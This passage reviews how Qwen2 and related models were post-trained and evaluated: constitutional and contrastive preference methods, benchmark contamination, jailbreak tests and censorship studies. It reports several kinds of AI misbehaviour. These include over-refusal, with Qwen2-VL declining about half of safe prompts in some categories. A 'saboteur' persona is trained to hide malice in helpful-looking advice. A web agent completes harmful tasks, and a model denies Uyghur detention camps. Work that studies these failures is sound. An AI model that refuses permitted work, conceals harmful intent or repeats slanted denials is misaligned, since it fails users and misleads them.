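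Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started with a model trained with human feedback to be helpful but not to avoid harm. The first stage used 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of them, and a model had written the rest. The model being trained answered each prompt, then criticised its answer under a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, repeating the critique and rewrite four times. In one example, the model first recommends an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticises this answer because the break-in would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and rewrites it to advise against doing so. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers.

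In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model chose the less harmful answer under one of 16 principles, such as which answer "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The label was a probability, so it showed when the choice was close. Bai and colleagues trained a preference model on these comparisons and 135,296 judgments of helpfulness, all made by people, then used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

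Crowdworkers who chatted with the models found the resulting model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the researchers had told these crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained the model's objections over equally harmless evasive ones, while the older human labels used to train the other models had probably rewarded evasiveness.

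After too much reinforcement learning, the model scolded users or added stock reassurance to most of its answers to harmful prompts, telling people that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". A preference model measures answer quality only approximately, and long training exploits its errors. Bai and colleagues improved the model's behaviour by rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction and by using less extreme labels. When the judging model reasoned in words before choosing, its probabilities were almost always close to 0% or 100%, so they limited them to between 40% and 60%.

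### When the instruction supplies the label

In Constitutional AI, both answers come from the same prompt and a judge decides between them. In Qwen2's description, the label comes from the instruction. If $c^+$ tells the model to follow a principle and $c^-$ tells it to break one, the pair is

$$y^+ \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, c^+), \qquad y^- \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, c^-)$$

and no judge has to read either answer. The Qwen2 report says only that the responses served as "a reference" for the training data, which leaves room for a later check but does not describe one.

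The closest published method with experiments is reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation, introduced in *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) by researchers at Meta and two Californian universities. They added short contrasting descriptions to the same prompt, such as a request for a harmless or a harmful response, and always labelled the answer to the first version as better. They kept the two prompts otherwise nearly identical so that the answers would not also differ in unrelated ways that preference training could pick up. If rule-breaking answers tended to be shorter, for instance, the model might learn to write longer answers.

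They compared this with their own version of Constitutional AI's second stage. They also tried keeping the contrasting answers but having a judge relabel them. They trained LLaMA-7B in every case, using preference data from either LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model trained on labels from the prompts.

| Alternative | Test prompts | Data from 7B | Data from 30B |
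|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, judge picks | Harmlessness | 84.8 | 60.3 |
| Same prompt, judge picks | Helpfulness | 85.4 | 47.8 |
| Same prompt, judge picks | Story outlines | 78.5 | 35.9 |
| Contrasting prompts, judge relabels | Harmlessness | 86.0 | 54.6 |
| Contrasting prompts, judge relabels | Helpfulness | 86.3 | 47.3 |
| Contrasting prompts, judge relabels | Story outlines | 88.8 | 36.4 |

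The 7B LLaMA model could write a good and a bad answer on request but was poor at telling them apart. The 30B model was a much better judge, and most of RLCD's advantage disappeared. Human raters were more favorable to RLCD at 30B, rating it equal to or slightly better than the same-prompt method on every task. Qwen2's largest model was stronger than either LLaMA model, so having a model judge the answers might have worked at least as well for the Qwen team. Taking the label from the instruction would still have required less compute.

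This method is only safe if the model follows the instruction to break a principle. RLCD used base models, which had no safety training. If the Qwen team used chat models, some would probably have refused. Both answers would then be refusals, and DPO would make one of them less likely for no good reason. If the answer labelled as the violation were the more thoughtful refusal, the pair would train the model to prefer the less thoughtful one.

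Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, measured how often such labels hold up. They generated pairs much as RLCD does and then scored each one:

$$R = \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x, c^+)}{\pi(y^+ \mid x, c^-)} - \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x, c^+)}{\pi(y^- \mid x, c^-)}$$

The score is high when the first answer is much more likely under the good prompt than under the bad one and the second answer is not. Two similar refusals would score near zero. On one safety dataset, GPT-4 preferred the answer labeled better in 80% of pairs that scored above 30, but in only 35% of those that scored between 0 and 10. Some of the remaining pairs may have been ties, but labels that GPT-4 agrees with only 35% of the time are of little use for training.

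The score needs no outside judge. With LLaMA2-7B, it matched human preferences on 79.4% of generated pairs, compared with 56.8% when the same model was asked in words which answer was better. When Liu and colleagues also used the score in DPO, the resulting model won 30% of comparisons against one trained without it and lost 17%.

A pair of answers can be labelled correctly and still be too easy. Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol is dangerous for a child. A deliberately harmful answer is easy to reject, but it is difficult to choose between a refusal, a bare number, and a number with advice about whom to call. Obvious contrasts also soon contribute little to training because of how DPO weights pairs. Yang, Klein and colleagues recognise the trade-off between accurate labels and harder pairs, and suggest making the two answers more alike when a reliable judge is available. The Qwen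 team's online phase may have supplied some harder pairs, since it compared ordinary answers.

### Later tests on small open models

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) uses a more recent design that avoids asking for bad answers. A larger model, given a constitution of about ten first-person statements, wrote the preferred answers. The small model being trained supplied the rejected answers by replying as it normally would. DPO therefore trained the small model away from its current behaviour and towards the behaviour the researchers wanted. However, because the two sets of answers came from different models, they also differed in ways unrelated to the constitution.

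Maiya and colleagues then had each small model write about its own character and talk to itself, and trained it on the results. They used 11 personas and versions of Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The average correlation between the three models' rankings of the traits they preferred to express rose from 0.44 to 0.87. Scores on common benchmarks hardly changed. One persona was a saboteur that hid malice in apparently helpful advice, so the method can instil bad principles as well as good ones.

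*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated both stages of Constitutional AI on Llama 3-8B, with DPO in place of reinforcement learning and GPT-4o as the judge. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. But the model's average MT-Bench score also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46, mostly because it answered follow-up questions less well, and it sometimes repeated polite closing lines over and over. Zhang suggests that small models may lack the ability to improve themselves, but traced the repetition to strings of emojis in the revised answers, which a simple filter could have removed.

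Self-criticism is unreliable at this size too. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (Chacón Menke and Tan, 2025) tested it on four models after removing their tendency to refuse. It made the answers of the two Llama-based models much safer, but Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5-7B often failed to detect the harm in theirs. Removing refusals also lowered Qwen2.5's score on a test of moral judgment, so the result may not apply to the unmodified model.

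The wording of principles also matters. In *C3AI* (2025), Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues had a model choose between pairs of answers under 185 principles. Its choices matched people's more closely when the principle was positive ("most reliable") than when it was negative ("least unreliable"). Yet models fine-tuned on a constitution followed the negative principles better. Qwen2's constitution listed both things to do and things to avoid, and the model may not have learned the two equally well.

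### The unpublished principles

Bai and colleagues argued that developers cannot avoid choosing some set of principles, even if these stay hidden. One of their aims was to replace tens of thousands of labels, too many for anyone to read and summarise, with a short list that anyone can read. They published their 16 principles and the prompts, and admitted that they had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way. Other developers have also disclosed the sources of their principles. Apertus, a Swiss model, follows principles derived from Swiss constitutional values, according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026).

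The Qwen2 report does not disclose its principles, how many there were, or who wrote them. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) proposes judging a constitution partly by whether its principles are clear, actionable and consistent with one another. Nobody outside Alibaba can apply those tests to Qwen2's principles. When Qwen2 refuses a request, an outsider cannot tell whether the refusal comes from a written principle, a mislabelled pair, or another part of its training.

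## How well the finished models did and what that says about the data

Yang and colleagues report no ablation for any of the four methods, so their results do not show what each one contributed. They credit the instruct model's results jointly to the pretrained model and to better post-training data and techniques. In its June 2024 announcement, Qwen also credited the automated methods and training recipe as a group. The closest substitute for an ablation is to compare how much each generation of Qwen improved from its base version to its instruct version.

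### From base model to instruct model

The table compares Qwen2 with the previous generation, Qwen1.5, on competition mathematics (MATH), school word problems (GSM8K) and short programs (HumanEval). Each cell gives the base score, the instruct score and the gain. The last two columns differ because the Qwen team published two sets of results for the same instruct models.

| Size and test | Qwen1.5 | Qwen2, July report | Qwen2, June announcement |
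|---|---|---|---|
| 72B, MATH | 34.1 → 42.5 (+8.4) | 51.1 → 69.0 (+17.9) | 51.1 → 59.7 (+8.6) |
| 72B, GSM8K | 79.5 → 82.7 (+3.2) | 89.5 → 93.2 (+3.7) | 89.5 → 91.1 (+1.6) |
| 72B, HumanEval | 46.3 → 71.3 (+25.0) | 64.6 → 86.0 (+21.4) | 64.6 → 86.0 (+21.4) |
| 7B, MATH | 20.3 → 23.2 (+2.9) | 44.2 → 52.9 (+8.7) | 44.2 → 49.6 (+5.4) |
| 7B, GSM8K | 62.5 → 60.3 (−2.2) | 79.9 → 85.7 (+5.8) | 79.9 → 82.3 (+2.4) |
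| 7B, HumanEval | 36.0 → 46.3 (+10.3) | 51.2 → 79.9 (+28.7) | 51.2 → 79.9 (+28.7) |

How much post-training improved the 72B Qwen2 on MATH depends on which of its two published scores is used. With the July score, the gain is more than twice that of its predecessor, Qwen1.5, which looks encouraging because rejection sampling targets exactly this kind of problem. The June score is 9.3 points lower and makes the two gains practically the same. The team later added a footnote saying that the report takes precedence, but did not explain the difference in either document. Both documents give the same MATH scores for Qwen1.5-72B and for Llama-3-70B, Meta's rival model. If the team changed its prompts or marking and rescored only Qwen2, part of the larger gain is an artefact of that change.

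The 7B comparison is more reliable, since Qwen2 gained more on all three tests whichever document the scores come from. Post-training probably improved for the smaller model. The cause could be better data, better training methods, or a base model that learned more from either.

Even within one generation, the change in score from base to chat model varies a lot. On MATH, the 110-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 scored 49.6 as a base model and 42.0 as a chat model, while the 72B model rose by 8.4 points. Fine-tuning may have hurt the larger model, or the team may have prompted the two versions differently. The team showed base models four worked examples on MATH and five on GSM8K, but does not say how many it showed the instruct models. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that switching to Qwen's official chat format was enough to sharply lower the scores of two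 Qwen2.5 base models.

Scores near 100 also leave little room for improvement. On HumanEval, the 72B Qwen2 gained fewer points over its base model than Qwen1.5 did, but it eliminated a larger share of its base model's errors (60%, compared with 47% for Qwen1.5).

Yang and colleagues also mixed instruction data into the base model's pretraining and used earlier Qwen models to write some of the pretraining text. Subtracting the base model's score from the finished model's score removes whatever that material contributed. The remaining gain combines the effects of SFT and both phases of DPO, which can't be separated because the team published no scores for the stages in between.

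### Whether the models had seen the tests

A model can also score well because test questions, or close copies of them, were in its training data. Yang and colleagues tried to remove such material, known as contamination. Besides matching short runs of tokens, they required a training sequence $s_t$ to meet two conditions against some test sequence $s_e$ before they dropped it:

$$|\text{LCS}(s_t, s_e)| \geq 13 \quad \text{and} \quad |\text{LCS}(s_t, s_e)| \geq 0.6 \min(|s_t|, |s_e|)$$

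LCS is the longest list of tokens that both sequences contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a 40-token question, a longer training passage would have to share at least 24 tokens in this way to be removed. The second condition leaves passages in the training data if they share only a stock phrase or a common equation with a test.

The team then checked for remaining overlap with a stricter rule, which flags a test item if any 13 consecutive tokens also occur in the training data. This flagged 75.0% of HumanEval, 31.7% of MATH, 11.2% of MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and 0.7% of GSM8K. Yang and colleagues consider most of the flags false positives, caused by code and equations so common that seeing them gives no real advantage. On the unflagged items, the 72B model scored 87.0 on HumanEval and 74.6 on MATH, compared with 86.0 and 69.0 on the full tests.

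If the model had recited answers to the flagged questions and failed the others, removing the flagged questions would have lowered its score. The check makes inflation on that scale unlikely, but it cannot rule out a smaller effect, because the flagged questions may be harder or easier than the rest. Judging from the MATH figures, the model solved about 57% of the flagged problems and 74.6% of the rest. Even if memorisation had raised the flagged score from 45% to 57%, the unflagged score would still have been higher.

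*Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found that removing suspected leaks from MMLU raised some models' accuracy because models also get leaked questions wrong. Qwen2-72B's rise from 82.3 to 83.2 on the unflagged part of MMLU is therefore only weak evidence that leaks had no effect.

Reworded copies of test problems are harder to find. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the Olmo 3 model for passages that teach the solution to a test problem in different words. A 13-token overlap rule caught 6.09% of the copies they found for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and 0.10% of those for MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks.

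They also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test, and its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. If something similar happened in Qwen2, scores on the unflagged questions would have risen too, and comparing them with scores on the full test would not reveal the contamination. Automated synthesis could even hide contamination, since a model that adds constraints to a leaked question may change it enough for the filter to miss it, though nobody has shown that this happened in Qwen2.

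Researchers have found signs of benchmark leakage in the model generations before and after Qwen2. In *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave models the opening of a benchmark example and asked for the next five tokens, repeating this from five starting points in each example. The first-generation Qwen-1.8B predicted the tokens correctly from all five starting points in 223 GSM8K training examples, 67 MATH training examples and 25 MATH test examples. The test examples are more troubling than the training examples, which developers can legitimately train on, though comparisons are unfair when they don't disclose it.

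Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2's successors the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem version of MATH. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialised mathematics model, reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of problems and the general Qwen2.5-7B did so for 21.2%, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer set, all three scored 0%. When *VAR-MATH* (2025) changed the numbers in problems from a 2023 American competition, the specialised model's score fell by 38.5%, even with partial credit.

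Memorisation also makes gains from post-training harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with random rewards. Its MATH-500 score still rose, mostly because the model adapted to the answer format and retrieved memorised material. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. So even the full 17.9-point gain on MATH would not prove that rejection sampling had taught Qwen2 new mathematics. Wu and colleagues did not test Qwen2 itself, whose training data remains private.

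### Following instructions

On IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable constraints, the 72B instruct model scored 77.6, up from 55.8 for Qwen1.5 and about level with Llama-3-70B's 77.3. Dong and colleagues' controlled experiments make it plausible that verification functions contributed to the gain, but changes to the pretrained model may have contributed too.

The smaller models did much worse. The 57B model scored 59.9 and the 7B model 54.7, while Meta's Llama-3-8B scored 72.1. Qwen2's score fell 23 points from the large model to the 7B, compared with only about 5 points between Meta's large and small models. If every Qwen2 model trained on much the same examples, those examples were not enough to teach a small model the skill. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the gap at 7B and propose to close it with better post-training data.

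The Qwen team gives a similar explanation for Qwen2-72B's narrow loss to Llama-3-70B in the team's own English tests, where Qwen2-72B averaged 72.9 and Llama-3-70B 74.1. The team suspects that pretraining included too little English text and that the post-training data was too limited and too uniform.

Qwen2-72B had mixed results on broader measures of helpfulness. It scored 48.1 on Arena-Hard, where a language model judges answers to difficult user requests, while Llama-3-70B scored 41.1. But it ranked below Llama-3-70B on the LMSYS leaderboard, which is based on people's votes between anonymous answers. The programmer Willison (2024) noted that soon after Qwen2's release, it was 15th and Llama-3-70B was 11th.

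### Writing and role-play

Data repurposing is the hardest method to assess, because the Qwen team published no dedicated test of literary writing or role-play. The closest evidence is a human evaluation in ten languages other than English and Chinese. For each language, one professional annotator who specialized in it scored answers from 1 to 5.

| Model | Creation | Knowledge | Understanding | Mathematics |
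|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 4.36 | 3.41 | 4.07 | 3.61 |
| GPT-4o | 4.45 | 3.76 | 4.35 | 3.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4.42 | 3.64 | 4.45 | 3.81 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.89 | 3.37 | 3.67 | 2.97 |

Qwen2 came within a tenth of a point of the best model on creation but barely beat GPT-3.5-Turbo on knowledge. Each language had only one annotator, so the creation score in each depends heavily on one person's taste. The team does not describe the creation tasks, which may have included emails and advertisements as well as stories.

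### Harmful requests

For safety, the team collected jailbreak prompts, which try to get round a model's safety training, and translated them into several languages. The report gives these percentages of harmful responses:

| Model | Illegal activity | Fraud | Privacy | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 0.00 | 2.41 | 2.47 | 22.91 |
| GPT-4 | 0.00 | 3.40 | 3.37 | 23.63 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 6.87 | 8.49 | 15.03 | 33.82 |

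Qwen2 was clearly safer on these prompts than Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Yang and colleagues say it also did better than GPT-4. In June, the team had called Qwen2 and GPT-4 comparable, based on significance tests. Its figures at the time showed Qwen2 doing worse on pornography, at 31% against GPT-4's 27%, and at 63% against 37% in English.

"Comparable" is the more cautious reading. The English percentages in the announcement are all consistent with a test of 30 prompts per category. If each of the other eight languages had about as many, the report's 0.7-point lead on pornography is a difference of about two responses.

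Performance on a fixed set of jailbreaks is also weak evidence of how a model will handle new attacks. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed et al., 2024) compared nine models, none from Qwen, on harmful requests with and without automatically generated attack text. The attacks made their safety scores 25.9% worse on average.

A model can do well on such tests by refusing too many requests, and the Qwen team did not report how often Qwen2 refused harmless ones. HELM Safety tests for this with XSTest, which includes harmless questions such as how to "kill" a computer process. Kaiyom and colleagues ran it on Qwen2-72B-Instruct and 23 other models but did not single out Qwen2 when describing the results.

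*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) gives more detailed results for Qwen2-VL, a sibling model that also accepts images. Qwen2-VL refused 90.85% of unsafe prompts, the highest rate of any model tested. It also did worst on safe prompts, refusing about half of them in some categories, such as role-play and questions about the private details of fictional characters. DeepSeek-R1 refused 81.3% of the unsafe prompts but only 3.9% of the safe ones. If the text-only Qwen2 behaved similarly, some of its good safety results came from refusing too readily, which also blocked harmless requests.

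The models' caution in conversation did not carry over to operating websites. McGill NLP's *SafeArena Leaderboard* tests models that do this on a user's behalf. The 72B version of Qwen2-VL refused 0.8% of the time, compared with 30.2% for GPT-4o, and completed 26.0% of the harmful tasks. Qwen2's published safety categories cover conversation, and its constitutional data may have too.

### Politically sensitive questions

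For *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct*, Leonard Lin (2024) tested the 7B instruct model by hand within days of its release, on topics such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, the Uyghurs and internet censorship. Lin collected about 95 questions that the model reliably refused in English. When Lin asked them in Chinese, refusals fell by more than 80%. The selection exaggerates this difference because it excluded questions that the model refused only in Chinese.

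The model's answers in Chinese were often worse than a refusal. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, it refused in English, but in Chinese it called the camps a lie spread by people with bad intentions. When asked in Chinese about the "chained woman", a trafficking victim found chained in a hut in 2022, it told an unrelated story set in the 1930s. Counting only refusals would have made both of these Chinese answers look like improvements.

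Lin then altered the model's parameters to suppress refusals in general. The refusal rate on these questions dropped from nearly 100% to about 20%, but the new English answers tended to repeat the political slant of the Chinese ones, including the denial of the camps.

The China Media Project found a similar contrast between languages in a later test of a Qwen model. According to Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem*, the model's answers to a question about foreign criticism of China were more evasive in English than in Chinese or Danish.

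Refusal rates do not show why a model refused. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will assist influence campaigns, compares responses to claims critical of China with responses to other political claims. Compliance by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was 64 points lower on the critical claims, partly because its provider's filter blocked 55 of the 200 prompts. Lin ran Qwen2 on a local machine without such a filter, so the refusals came from the model itself.

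Outside tests cannot trace those refusals to one data method. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* reports that Chinese rules require public generative AI services to "uphold core socialist values". Alibaba could have written such a requirement into its constitution, its instructions to annotators or its choice of demonstrations. The slant could also come from pretraining. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) argue in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* that a model can absorb the bias from censored text without any alignment data. Lin saw little or none of this behaviour in the Dolphin models, which outside developers fine-tuned from Qwen2's base models with their own data. That points towards Alibaba's post-training, but Lin did not test the Dolphin models systematically, and new fine-tuning can also cover up a bias from pretraining.
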